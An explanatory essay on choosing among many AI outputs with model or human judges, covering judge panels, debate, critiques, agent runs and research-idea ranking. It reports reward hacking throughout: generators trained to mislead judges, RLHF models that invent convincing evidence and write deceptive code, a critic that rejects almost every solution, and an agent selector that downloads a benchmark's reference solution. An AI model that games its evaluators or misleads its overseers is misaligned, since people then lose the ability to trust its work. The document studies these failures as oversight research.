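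Detecting errors that all the judges in a panel share requires a measure of quality from outside the panel. A single outside judge isn't enough, because noise in its scores looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside measures with unrelated errors, such as an exact check and a separate judge, but there is no exact check for advice.

Liu and colleagues' training experiments show that agreement can be badly misleading. They trained generators on scores from small judges and measured the results with a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. When the small judges didn't reason, their scores rose almost to the maximum, but the reference judge's scores eventually fell. Using larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

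Both scores kept rising with judges that had learned to reason from the reference judge's reasoning. But the researchers read 100 outputs from one of these generators, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it consistently misled the judges instead of doing the tasks well. Changing the reference judge's instructions to counter this strategy didn't work.

The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, the judge on a creative-writing benchmark, where they beat the baseline model's answers about 90% of the time. The other two generators Liu and colleagues trained did less well there. Three judges gave high marks to bad outputs from the same generator, but their verdicts were far from independent. Two of the judges, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, come from OpenAI, and the third was trained using gpt-oss-120b.

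Testing the judges on ordinary answers would not have revealed the danger. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 0.88 for agreement with the reference judge, slightly above the 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning. Yet training a model with the larger judge lowered the scores the reference judge gave it, while training with the smaller one raised them because the model's answers misled the reference judge too.

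### Selection applies less pressure than this training

Best-of-N is much less likely to find such outputs, because it doesn't train the generator. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges, the reference judge's score rose slowly until about step 700 to 1,000, then much faster. Each step used a batch of 1,024, so by step 700 the judge had scored at least 700,000 outputs, and each step had made high-scoring outputs more likely in the next. A best-of-16 system scores 16 drafts per request and carries nothing over to the next request.

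Best-of-16 can make any output at most 16 times more likely, so it would hardly ever return a very rare one. Liu and colleagues don't report how often their untrained generators produced misleading outputs, but the long delay before the scores rose sharply suggests that such outputs were rare.

This protection is weaker if the developer has already trained the generator on scores from similar judges. Drafts that mislead such judges may then be common among the 16, and selection would favour those drafts from the start.

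## Can human judges supply the missing check?

The woman with the job offer could read the drafts and choose for herself. She can draw on what she knows about her father and what the job means to her, which a panel of models can't. But 64 drafts of 500 words each would take her more than two hours to read. It would be more practical for a model to score all the drafts and show her the few that score highest.

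### What a shortlist leaves out

Suppose the model shows her the four highest-scoring drafts, and she always picks the best one. The scores come from the judge with the 1% defect, which gives its highest scores to worthless drafts. She ends up with a worthless draft only if all four are worthless.

| Drafts | Judge alone picks a worthless draft | All four on the shortlist are worthless |
|---|---|---|
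| 64 | 47% | 0.4% |
| 256 | 92% | 25% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 99% |

With 64 drafts, ten minutes of reading removes nearly all the harm. But above 400 drafts, the pool contains more than four worthless drafts on average, and they fill the whole shortlist.

She can reject a bad draft on the judge's shortlist, but she can't recover a good one that was left off it. Perhaps eight of the 64 drafts explain how to arrange her father's care from another city, which is what she most needs to know. If the judge's scores are unrelated to this, at least one of the eight reaches the shortlist only 42% of the time, the same as if she had read four drafts at random. If the judge ranks all eight in the bottom half because they sound less confident, none of them reaches the shortlist.

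A developer could test a shortlist by replacing one of the four drafts with a random one from the other 60, without telling readers which. If readers chose the random draft about a quarter of the time, the judge's ranking would be no better than random selection at finding drafts they prefer.

The assumption that she always picks the best of the four is also generous. Reward models learn from people's preferences, so they probably make some of the same mistakes as people. The shortlist could then favour the drafts most likely to mislead her.

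### Approval can rise without correctness

The best-known evidence that people approve of wrong answers comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The paper studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a generator on a reward that imitates human approval. One generator answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Another wrote programs and was rewarded for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because people who check programs tend to write only a few simple tests.

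People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Approval rose in all three experiments, but correctness hardly changed. The last two columns cover only problems that the generator got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
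|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training had made the generators' wrong answers harder to detect. Their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence they invented was more convincing. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, even though the evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the generator's wrong answers misled people far less often, so the reward was the main cause of the problem.

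The time limits made the task very hard. A passage of about 5,000 tokens takes around 15 minutes to read properly. Even before training, people misjudged over 40% of the answers to questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Someone with ten minutes to judge four short drafts is in a better position, at least for faults visible in the text.

The generators were small and are now old, but newer models show a similar pattern when a model is the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, using a smaller Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

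As with the other training results, we can't use these figures to predict the effect of drawing 64 drafts from a fixed generator. But if earlier training on human preferences has made convincing mistakes common, a judge with similar preferences would shortlist them.

### More claims persuade, whether or not they are true

In the main experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21p, compared with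 7p for professional canvassers.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the partner's share of inaccurate claims (correlation 0.05).

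Choosing among drafts is a different task from the one in these experiments. The researchers told the AI to persuade, and they didn't ask the listeners to look for errors or compare two texts. The effect on opinions also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months. So we can't use the results to estimate how often the woman would choose the wrong draft.

They do suggest which wrong draft she might choose. A rubric that mostly rewards content favours fuller drafts, and a reader who takes many claims as a sign of a strong case may favour them too. She would then repeat the judge's mistake. Giving her drafts of similar length might reduce the problem, although Hackenburg and colleagues limited length and speed together, so they can't show how much each mattered.

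### Critiques and debates

A reader can judge an answer better if another model helps her find its faults. Without that help, she is roughly in the position of the judge in a *consultancy*, who questions a single, stronger model that argues for an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this is the position of anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer.

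The simplest form of help is a written critique.

1. A critic model reads the request and one draft, and decides whether the draft is sound.
2. If it finds a serious fault, it explains the fault and quotes the sentence that contains it.
3. The reader checks the criticism against the draft, a source or what she knows.
4. She keeps or rejects the draft, and does the same for the other three.

With a limit of 150 words, four critiques would add about three minutes to her reading.

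In a debate, both sides get to speak. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do.

1. Two models receive opposing answers to the same question.
2. Each writes an argument for its answer without seeing the other's.
3. Each then reads the other's argument, attacks it and defends its own.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge reads the whole exchange and chooses an answer.

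Irving and colleagues hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to refute, which would give the truthful side an advantage.

### Selecting for persuasive arguments

Best-of-N could make debate less useful to judges by selecting the most persuasive arguments for false answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters, but not the judges, could read. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

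For every argument, a debater wrote several versions and a preference model picked the most persuasive. Like the judge, the preference model had no access to the story. The next table gives the judges' accuracy when each argument was picked from 16 versions.

| Help for the judge | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One model arguing, right half the time | 54% | 78% |
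| Two models debating | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then varied N, with a model as the judge. As selection made debaters more persuasive, the judge became more accurate, because arguments for the right answer improved more than arguments for the wrong one. But in consultancy, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, and those defending wrong answers gained most from selection. The researchers suspect that ordinary training had already taught the models to argue well for right answers, leaving them more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones.

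The consultancy result is a warning for ordinary best-of-N, which also selects a one-sided text by how well it convinces a judge. But the experiment fixed the consultant's answer in advance and selected only the argument, so selection couldn't replace a wrong answer with a right one. By contrast, some of the woman's drafts say "go" and others say "stay", and a good judge can use the disagreement to choose between them. In both settings, selecting for persuasiveness can help or harm, depending on whether anyone argues back.

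The judges also had quotations to rely on. Without them, the model judge was less accurate under both methods, because debaters on the wrong side could lie more easily. Khan and colleagues expect debates to be useful only when they include evidence the judge can verify. A debate over the woman's decision could quote her contract or the cost of home care, but no document records how much she would miss her father.

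### Later tests of debate

Debate helps people less when the debaters can't show them hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge pairs of claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single model left accuracy about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

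An accuracy of 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss. The percentages are consistent with groups of only 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap between the final figures could easily be chance. Combining several people's verdicts after a debate, weighted by their confidence, gave an accuracy of 65.3%. Having groups discuss the question as well did not improve accuracy further.

Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy in both human experiments. Carro and colleagues found that the most confident 28% of verdicts were right 75% of the time. In Khan and colleagues' study, dropping verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and people got 94% of those right. A system could therefore ask the reader how sure she is, and offer more help or an unselected draft if she is unsure.

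Debaters can also sway judges with rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to its first point. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one of six language models, so the average trick in an ordinary debate may have a smaller effect.

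People were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. There were only four stories, and in each one the same side always spoke first, so the gap may be due to speaking order, or the two stories in which the truthful side began may have been easier. Showing a shortlist in random order takes almost no effort and would guard against a possible order effect.

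A single critique may help a judge nearly as much as a whole debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming or logic problems and a weaker model judged the solutions. For three of five pairs of models, adding a critic helped the judge tell right solutions from wrong ones, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong ones. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

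The critic didn't help in the other two pairs. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise its criticisms instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test both conditions before relying on a critic. A busy human judge could also accept every confident objection without checking it.

Critics can also mislead judges. In preliminary runs of the mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of critiques, and the critic learned to write long ones that persuaded the judge to reject almost every solution, right or wrong. When critiques could be no longer than 150 words, training with a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

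Kenton and colleagues describe two other 2026 studies of optimised critics. Wells and colleagues found that debate training made solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues used best-of-N instead of training, so their result is more relevant here. They found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising it added little. This suggests using one ordinary critique for each shortlisted draft rather than searching through many for the most persuasive.

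All of these experiments used questions with known answers because researchers needed them to count the judges' mistakes. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that their findings extend to tasks that no program can check, but say this is untested.

### Is judging easier than producing?

Khan and colleagues say that methods which use weaker judges to supervise stronger models assume that it is easier to recognise or criticise a correct answer than to produce one. Irving and colleagues' claim about lies is a stronger version of this assumption. If they are right, judges may still be able to assess answers from better generators, because better models can also help with the judging.

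The logic puzzle results in Elasky and colleagues' study support this. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles alone. With a critique from Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored 14 points higher at telling right solutions from wrong ones than it did with input only from the model that wrote the solution. A judge that can't find a solution can still test a proposed one against the puzzle's worked examples, and the critic can point to the example that doesn't fit.

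Wen and colleagues are more doubtful, arguing that as tasks become more complex, what looks correct to people differs more from what is correct. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues add that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that adversarial debate is too demanding for weak judges. It proposes that the models work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify.

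Assistance can help human judges at every level of model ability and still fall behind as models improve. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics. They also cite Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared oversight methods in four games. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

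Whether people can check open-ended work depends on what they have to know to judge it. A reader can tell that a story moved her without being able to write it, because her reaction is a large part of what makes the story good for her. A critic can't judge that part for her. Advice is harder to judge. To know whether "go" is good advice, a woman whose father is ill would need to foresee how his illness will develop and how she will feel about being away, which is also what makes the advice hard to write.

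Her judgment is most useful for things only she knows. She will notice at once if a draft assumes that her brother, who lives abroad, can help. A critic is more useful for things she could look up but wouldn't think to question, such as a draft's claim that her father qualifies for free home care. If all four drafts make that claim, she won't learn to question it by comparing them, but a single critique might prompt her to check.

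## What changes when the candidates are actions taken by an agent?

Unlike written advice, an agent's run changes things and leaves evidence of the changes. Suppose the woman wants to see the other city before she answers the job offer, and asks an agent to arrange the trip. She wants a return train on Tuesday for no more than £120. She must be home before her father's appointment at nine on Wednesday morning, and she wants the trip in the calendar she shares with her brother. The agent takes about 40 steps, clicking and typing, and its run ends with a ticket, a payment and a calendar entry.

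| What she needs to know | Evidence | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does she have a return ticket for Tuesday? | The railway's booking record | A program |
| Did it cost £120 or less? | The payment record | A program |
| Is the trip in the shared calendar? | The calendar | A program |
| Did anything else in the calendar change? | Copies from before and after the run | A program |
| Was an unexpected change unwanted? | The same two copies | Judgment |
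| Is getting home at 1 a.m. early enough? | The timetable | Judgment |
| Is a non-refundable ticket wise when her father is ill? | The fare rules | Judgment |

If a run deletes an old calendar entry that clashes with the train, a program can find the deletion, but someone has to decide whether the woman would have wanted it.

OSWorld is a popular test of agents that operate a computer. According to Epoch AI, the agent receives instructions and a virtual machine running Ubuntu, and a program scores each of the 361 tasks. Nobody will write such a program for one woman's train journey, so a system that makes several runs for her still needs a judge to choose among them.

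### Comparing short accounts of long runs

A run can include a hundred screenshots, most of them irrelevant to whether it succeeded. Behavior Judge, the method in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2026), therefore shortens each run before judging it. The method has four steps.

1. The agent attempts the task N times, each time from the same starting state.
2. For every step of a run, a model that can read images receives the action and the screenshots from before and after it. If the action was a click, the system marks the spot on the first screenshot and adds a close-up from the second.
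3. The model writes down what the step changed. These facts, together with the first and last screenshots, make up a short narrative of the run.
4. A judge reads all N narratives at once and picks one run, citing the facts behind its choice.

The screenshots guard against an agent's mistakes about its own work, such as missing the Save button and continuing as if it had saved the file.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested the method on OSWorld with ten runs per task.

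| Model running the agent | Average run | Each run scored separately | Behavior Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 49.8% | 50.4% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | not reported | 69.9% |

Five runs from GPT-5 and five from Claude Opus 4.5 raised the result to 72.6%, about the same as the human score of 72.4%. The 72.6% may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose this pair after comparing 11 combinations of models on the same benchmark.

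The judge that scored runs separately gave each one a mark from 1 to 5, and the system broke ties at random. The judge's choices improved slightly as the number of runs rose to about four, then got worse again by around ten. Comparing runs directly seems to have helped more than the narratives. A judge that compared the ten runs using only five screenshots from each reached 56.0%, which is 5.6 points above 50.4%, and the narratives added another 4.2 points.

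Selection from the same runs also improved when a stronger model wrote and judged the narratives. An agent based on a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-30B, succeeded 33.3% of the time on average. Choosing among ten of its runs raised this to 40.9% when Qwen3-VL-30B wrote and judged the narratives, and to 51.5% when GPT-5 did.

### The judge's mistakes

GPT-5's ten runs included both successes and failures on 159 tasks, and the judge could make a difference only on these. It picked a successful run 78.4% of the time. The published figures imply that a random choice would have succeeded about 62% of the time, so the judge achieved a little over 40% of the possible gain. This is close to the 38% achieved by Kwok and colleagues' judge on command-line tasks.

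The researchers then examined the 35 tasks on which the judge had apparently chosen wrongly. In 23 of them, they decided that the chosen run was right and OSWorld's script was wrong, usually because the script accepts only one predefined solution. Counting these choices as correct raised the judge's accuracy to 92.8%. But they describe no similar review of the choices the scripts had marked as correct, and reviewing only the apparent failures can't lower the figure.

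Eight of the remaining 12 mistakes came from false narratives. In one, the model overlooked a minus sign and reported that the agent had changed a photo's vibrancy to 17, when the actual value was −17.

The other four mistakes resemble the preference for fuller answers that Mahmoud and colleagues found with rubrics. The agent could write code as well as click, and in some runs it failed to notice that its code had already done the job. It then tried to redo the work by hand and overwrote the correct result. The judge preferred the long, reasonable-sounding narratives from these runs to the short ones from the successful runs, which finished in one step of code and left little to describe.

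### More runs, and newer agents

With GPT-5, the success rate was 64.7% for two runs, 66.1% for three, 68.0% for four, 66.9% for five and 69.9% for ten. The drop from four runs to five is about four tasks, so it could easily be chance. The success rate shows no sign of peaking by ten runs, but ten runs are too few to reveal a fault that affects one run in 1,000.

Extra runs also have to be long enough to finish. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had a small total number of steps to use, one longer run did better than several short ones. Ten full runs avoid this problem, but at an average of $0.72 each, they cost about $7 per task before any judging.

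Newer agents have beaten these results without selecting among runs. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces official scores for the version of the benchmark introduced in XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). In August 2026 the top system scored 90.2%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% with one run per task. When an agent already succeeds on most runs, using a judge to choose among them can improve its score less.

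Newer tasks leave more room for improvement. On OSWorld 2.1, GPT-6.1 Terra completed 53.8% of the work when set to low reasoning effort, according to OpenAI figures from October 2026 that Newsbricks gives in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra With 50% Lower API Pricing*. *OSWorld2.0* finds that agents tested on the preceding version lose track of constraints, guess when they should ask the user, and skip verification. An agent that makes these mistakes could book the woman a good train that arrives on Wednesday afternoon.

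### Choosing before each step

A system can also choose among possible actions before every step of a single run. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a generator propose several actions at each turn. A second model, the selector, read the task, the history and the proposed commands, and picked one. The system carried out only that action, added the result to the history and repeated the process.

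The test covered the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench v2.1, with four attempts at each. The table averages the results for two selectors, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Generator | No selection | Four proposals per turn | Eight proposals per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |

Runs needed 40% to 50% fewer turns, but the two models together wrote 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens. Both selectors were stronger than the generators and could solve more than 80% of the tasks on their own. A developer with access to either selector would probably do better by letting it run the agent.

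For K2-Horizon, selection mainly kept attempts from running out of context. With eight proposals, the share that did so fell from 4.2% to 0.1%, but the share that ended in a wrong submission stayed at about 20%. For Qwen3.6-35B, selection reduced wrong submissions from 44.9% to 34.6%. This difference matters when no test exists, because a user can see that an agent has failed to finish but may not notice that its finished work is wrong.

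One failure shows how a selector that looks for progress can miss a requirement. The task was to merge data from three sources and report conflicts under the labels `source_a`, `source_b` and `source_c`. Five of the eight proposals wrote a script with the right labels but didn't run it. The selector chose a script that used `a`, `b` and `c`, because that proposal also ran its script. The agent later checked the report against `a`, `b` and `c`, found nothing wrong and submitted it. The agent had passed this task in all four runs without selection.

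### Small choices add up

Choosing among N whole runs can make any run at most N times more likely. When the system chooses at every turn, that limit applies to each turn, and the factors multiply. With four proposals, each turn can add at most log 4 − 3/4, or 0.64 nats, to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Over the 41 turns of an average run, the total can reach 26 nats, compared with 0.64 for choosing once among four whole runs.

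The real figure is lower, because the proposals at a turn are often similar. But a selector with a consistent weakness could still lead an agent into a run that it would almost never have produced without the selector. A small N protects against this much less than it does when choosing among finished drafts.

Bhandari and colleagues give a condition for selection to help. The available gain is the difference in expected value between the best proposal and an average one, and the selection error is the difference between the best proposal and the chosen one. Selection improves the agent if the available gain exceeds the selection error, averaged over the situations the agent meets when using the selector. The selector can therefore help without finding the best action, but it must handle situations that its own earlier choices created.

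The researchers also looked for reward hacking, in which an agent passes the tests by a shortcut instead of doing the task. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reviewed all 2,300 passing attempts and flagged 17. Four came from the 430 passes without selection (0.9%) and 13 from the 1,870 passes with it (0.7%). Doubling the number of proposals from four to eight didn't increase the count either, which fell from nine to four.

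In one of the 13 cases, the selector itself chose the shortcut. The task was ambiguous, and the selector picked an action that tried to reach the benchmark's public code repository. It then kept picking actions that downloaded it and read the reference solution. Such cases seem rare on these tasks, although the reviewer was a version of one of the selectors and could miss the same problems.

### When the verifier predicts the outcome

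A selector that chooses before an action has to predict what the action will do. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when those predictions are wrong. They used a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot arm movements, and ran it in simulation on 60 tasks with safety rules, such as avoiding contact with a person's hand.

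At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short movements. A verifier simulated each one and gave equal weight to safety and progress. The researchers introduced three kinds of error into the verifier's simulation: 10 centimetres of random noise in the positions of objects, an arm that responded too weakly, and one that responded too strongly. The next table averages the results over the three errors.

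| | One proposal | 75 proposals, flawed verifier | 75 proposals, perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the task safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Broke a safety rule | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

On average, selection didn't make the robot worse, even with 75 proposals and a flawed verifier. But the verifier's errors removed about half of the improvement in safe completion and four-fifths of the improvement in safety.

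Some groups of tasks got worse as N grew. On the hardest tasks involving people, when the verifier simulated too strong an arm, safe completion fell from 82% at 30 proposals to 70% at 75. In a larger set of runs, it fell from 77% to 64%. Khattar and colleagues selected these groups after seeing the results, so these results show that a decline can happen but not how common it is. In one example, handing over a soda can, success fell from 50% to 10%, but with only ten attempts, that is a drop from five successes to one.

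The researchers then counted the unsafe movements that the verifier chose and wrongly predicted to be safe. As N grew, the count rose from 17 to 50 with the weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the strong one. In a separate analysis with noisy positions, which considered only movements predicted to be safe, it rose from 95 to 161. Each count comes from 400 episodes of up to 40 decisions, so these choices were rare.

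The rise from 95 to 161 may overstate the effect of N. With five proposals, the verifier found no movement that looked safe at 268 decisions, and the researchers excluded those decisions. With 75 proposals, it always found one, so the count of 161 also covers those decisions, which were probably among the most dangerous. The counts for the weak and strong arms don't have this problem, and both more than doubled.

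A safety filter can't remove such mistakes if it relies on the same predictions. Khattar and colleagues also tried soft selection, which picks at random but favours higher scores. The next table shows the best result reported for each error with 75 proposals.

| Verifier's error | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, soft | Violations, top score | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
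| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noisy positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

These gains are modest, and each row uses a different degree of softness, chosen after the results were known. Two of the figures for safe completion are higher than the perfect verifier's 49.8%. That could be chance, but the perfect verifier also checked only five control steps ahead, and a correct prediction over that span doesn't show whether a movement is the right start to the whole task.

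Changing the weights on safety and progress wasn't reliable either. With the weak arm, new weights lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8%. With noisy positions, the fitting procedure gave safety a weight of zero, and safe completion and violations both rose.

### Discarded runs can still do harm

When the woman receives one of 16 drafts, the other 15 affect nobody. But if an agent makes eight complete attempts to book her train, choosing the best one doesn't cancel the others, so she may own eight tickets, costing up to £960 in total, and her brother may find eight trips in the calendar.

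When runs act directly on the world, a judge can't remove the risk of harm by choosing well among them. Suppose one run in 100 deletes something important from a shared calendar. With ten runs, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, even if the judge always rejects that run. A better judge can make it safe to generate more answers, but it can't offset the risk that each extra run of this kind adds.

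One remedy is to isolate the runs. The operator saves a snapshot of the computer, gives each run its own copy, and keeps only the copy from the winning run. This suits a task such as editing a report, where the operator can discard seven of eight edited copies. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rely on this kind of isolation and warn that runs on a user's live desktop could interfere with one another.

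They also point out that separate machines don't isolate email, cloud storage or shopping carts. If two runs log in to the woman's railway account, the second may find the first one's ticket in the cart and conclude that the job is done. The runs are then no longer independent, and the cart may contain tickets from both.

Another remedy is to choose among proposed actions before taking one, as Bhandari and colleagues do. They argue that an agent working on a person's own machine often has no way to obtain N copies of that machine. If a selector picks one action at each turn, eight proposals to press "Pay" lead to at most one payment. But the selector has to choose without a booking record, because the booking doesn't exist yet, and if it wrongly picks "Pay", real money is spent.

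A system buying the train ticket could combine the two. Each run would search for tickets and stop before paying, the judge would compare the trains and fares the runs had found, and one run would then complete the purchase. The judge would see real prices and times, and the woman would pay only once. The developer would have to know which steps are hard to undo, including some that come before payment, such as reserving a seat or accepting a website's terms. None of these studies tests this arrangement.

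### Which of the defences from code still work?

Running each candidate in an isolated copy of the environment works as well for agents as it does for code when the copy contains everything the agent can change. It stops working once the agent uses an outside service that accepts a payment or sends a message. An operator can block the connection to that service, but then the agent can't finish the job and the judge can't see whether it would have succeeded.

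Checks on the final state also carry over, and they are the closest thing an agent has to a test suite. A program could reject any run whose ticket costs more than £120 before the judge compares the rest. But such a check covers only what its writer thought of. If a run bought a ticket with the right date and price but also signed the woman up for travel insurance, a check of the ticket would miss the insurance. Comparing full snapshots of her computer from before and after the run would catch unexpected changes there, but not a new insurance policy on a company's server.

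A final state also gives little information about how the agent reached it. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge whether a run meets each one. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on this measure and 83.4% on OSWorld. The two scores measure different things, so the gap doesn't show how many successful runs were faulty. Subgoals can still show where a run went wrong, which a pass or fail result can't, but this method relies on a judge again.

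The third defence is to judge the agent on evidence it can read but not change. If the task is to book a train ticket, for example, the judge should be given the railway's record of the booking, not the agent's statement that it has booked one. Behavior Judge does this in part by using screenshots from before and after each action. But the agent still influences what appears on the screen, and a long record of diligent clicking misled the judge even when every screenshot was genuine.

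## What changes when the candidates are research ideas or findings?

It may take months of experiments to learn whether a research idea is good, and a replication or years of use to learn whether a finding is right. We have to choose among the candidates before then. When an agent books a train, by contrast, we can check the booking against the railway's records within seconds.

Suppose the job in the other city is at a research laboratory, and the woman has three months to spend on one idea for improving language models. A model can write thousands of proposals for her, but a judge that ranks them has to predict the results of experiments nobody has run.

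### Ranking ideas before anyone tries them

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, write 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, all about better ways to prompt language models. They then discarded any idea whose embedding was too close to an earlier idea's, which left about 200 per topic. Distinct ideas became rarer as the model generated more, so the effective N was much closer to 200 than to 4,000.

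The same model ranked the remaining ideas in a Swiss tournament, which pairs proposals with similar numbers of wins. The researchers had first tested the model as a judge on papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and rewritten as proposals. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time.

Claude did much worse at judging new ideas. Seventy-nine experts reviewed ideas by people and by the model, and the researchers tested whether judges could tell the best-reviewed quarter from the worst-reviewed quarter. Claude was right 53.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The published percentages are consistent with a test of only 60 ideas, which would mean Claude got 32 right, compared with the 30 expected from guessing. The experts also often disagreed with each other, and rankings by one half of the reviewers matched those by the other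 half only 56.1% of the time.

The conference papers may have been easier to judge because they described finished projects, or because some of them were in the model's training data. Either way, a judge's accuracy on old papers was a poor predictor of its accuracy on new ideas.

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

In 2024 the experts rated the model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether such ratings predict results in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea on a topic that researcher had chosen. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and a short paper, and could change details but not the method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

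| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up slightly behind, although with so few projects the final difference could be chance. Chance may also explain some of the fall in their scores. These 24 ideas had averaged 6.0 on expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the 2024 study, and a group that happens to score high once tends to score lower the next time.

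Reviewers of a proposal often assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they noticed weak comparisons, high costs and small effects. Some AI proposals were also too ambitious to carry out in full. In six of them, the researchers replaced the planned human evaluations with automatic ones, but the AI ideas' scores still fell further than the human ideas' scores when Si and colleagues left those six out.

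The change in the ideas' ranking is a greater problem for selection than the fall in their scores. If every AI idea had lost exactly two points, the best proposal would still have been the best project. Among the AI ideas, the correlation between overall scores before and after the projects were carried out was −0.09, and for excitement scores it was −0.32. Among the human ideas, the overall correlation was 0.16.

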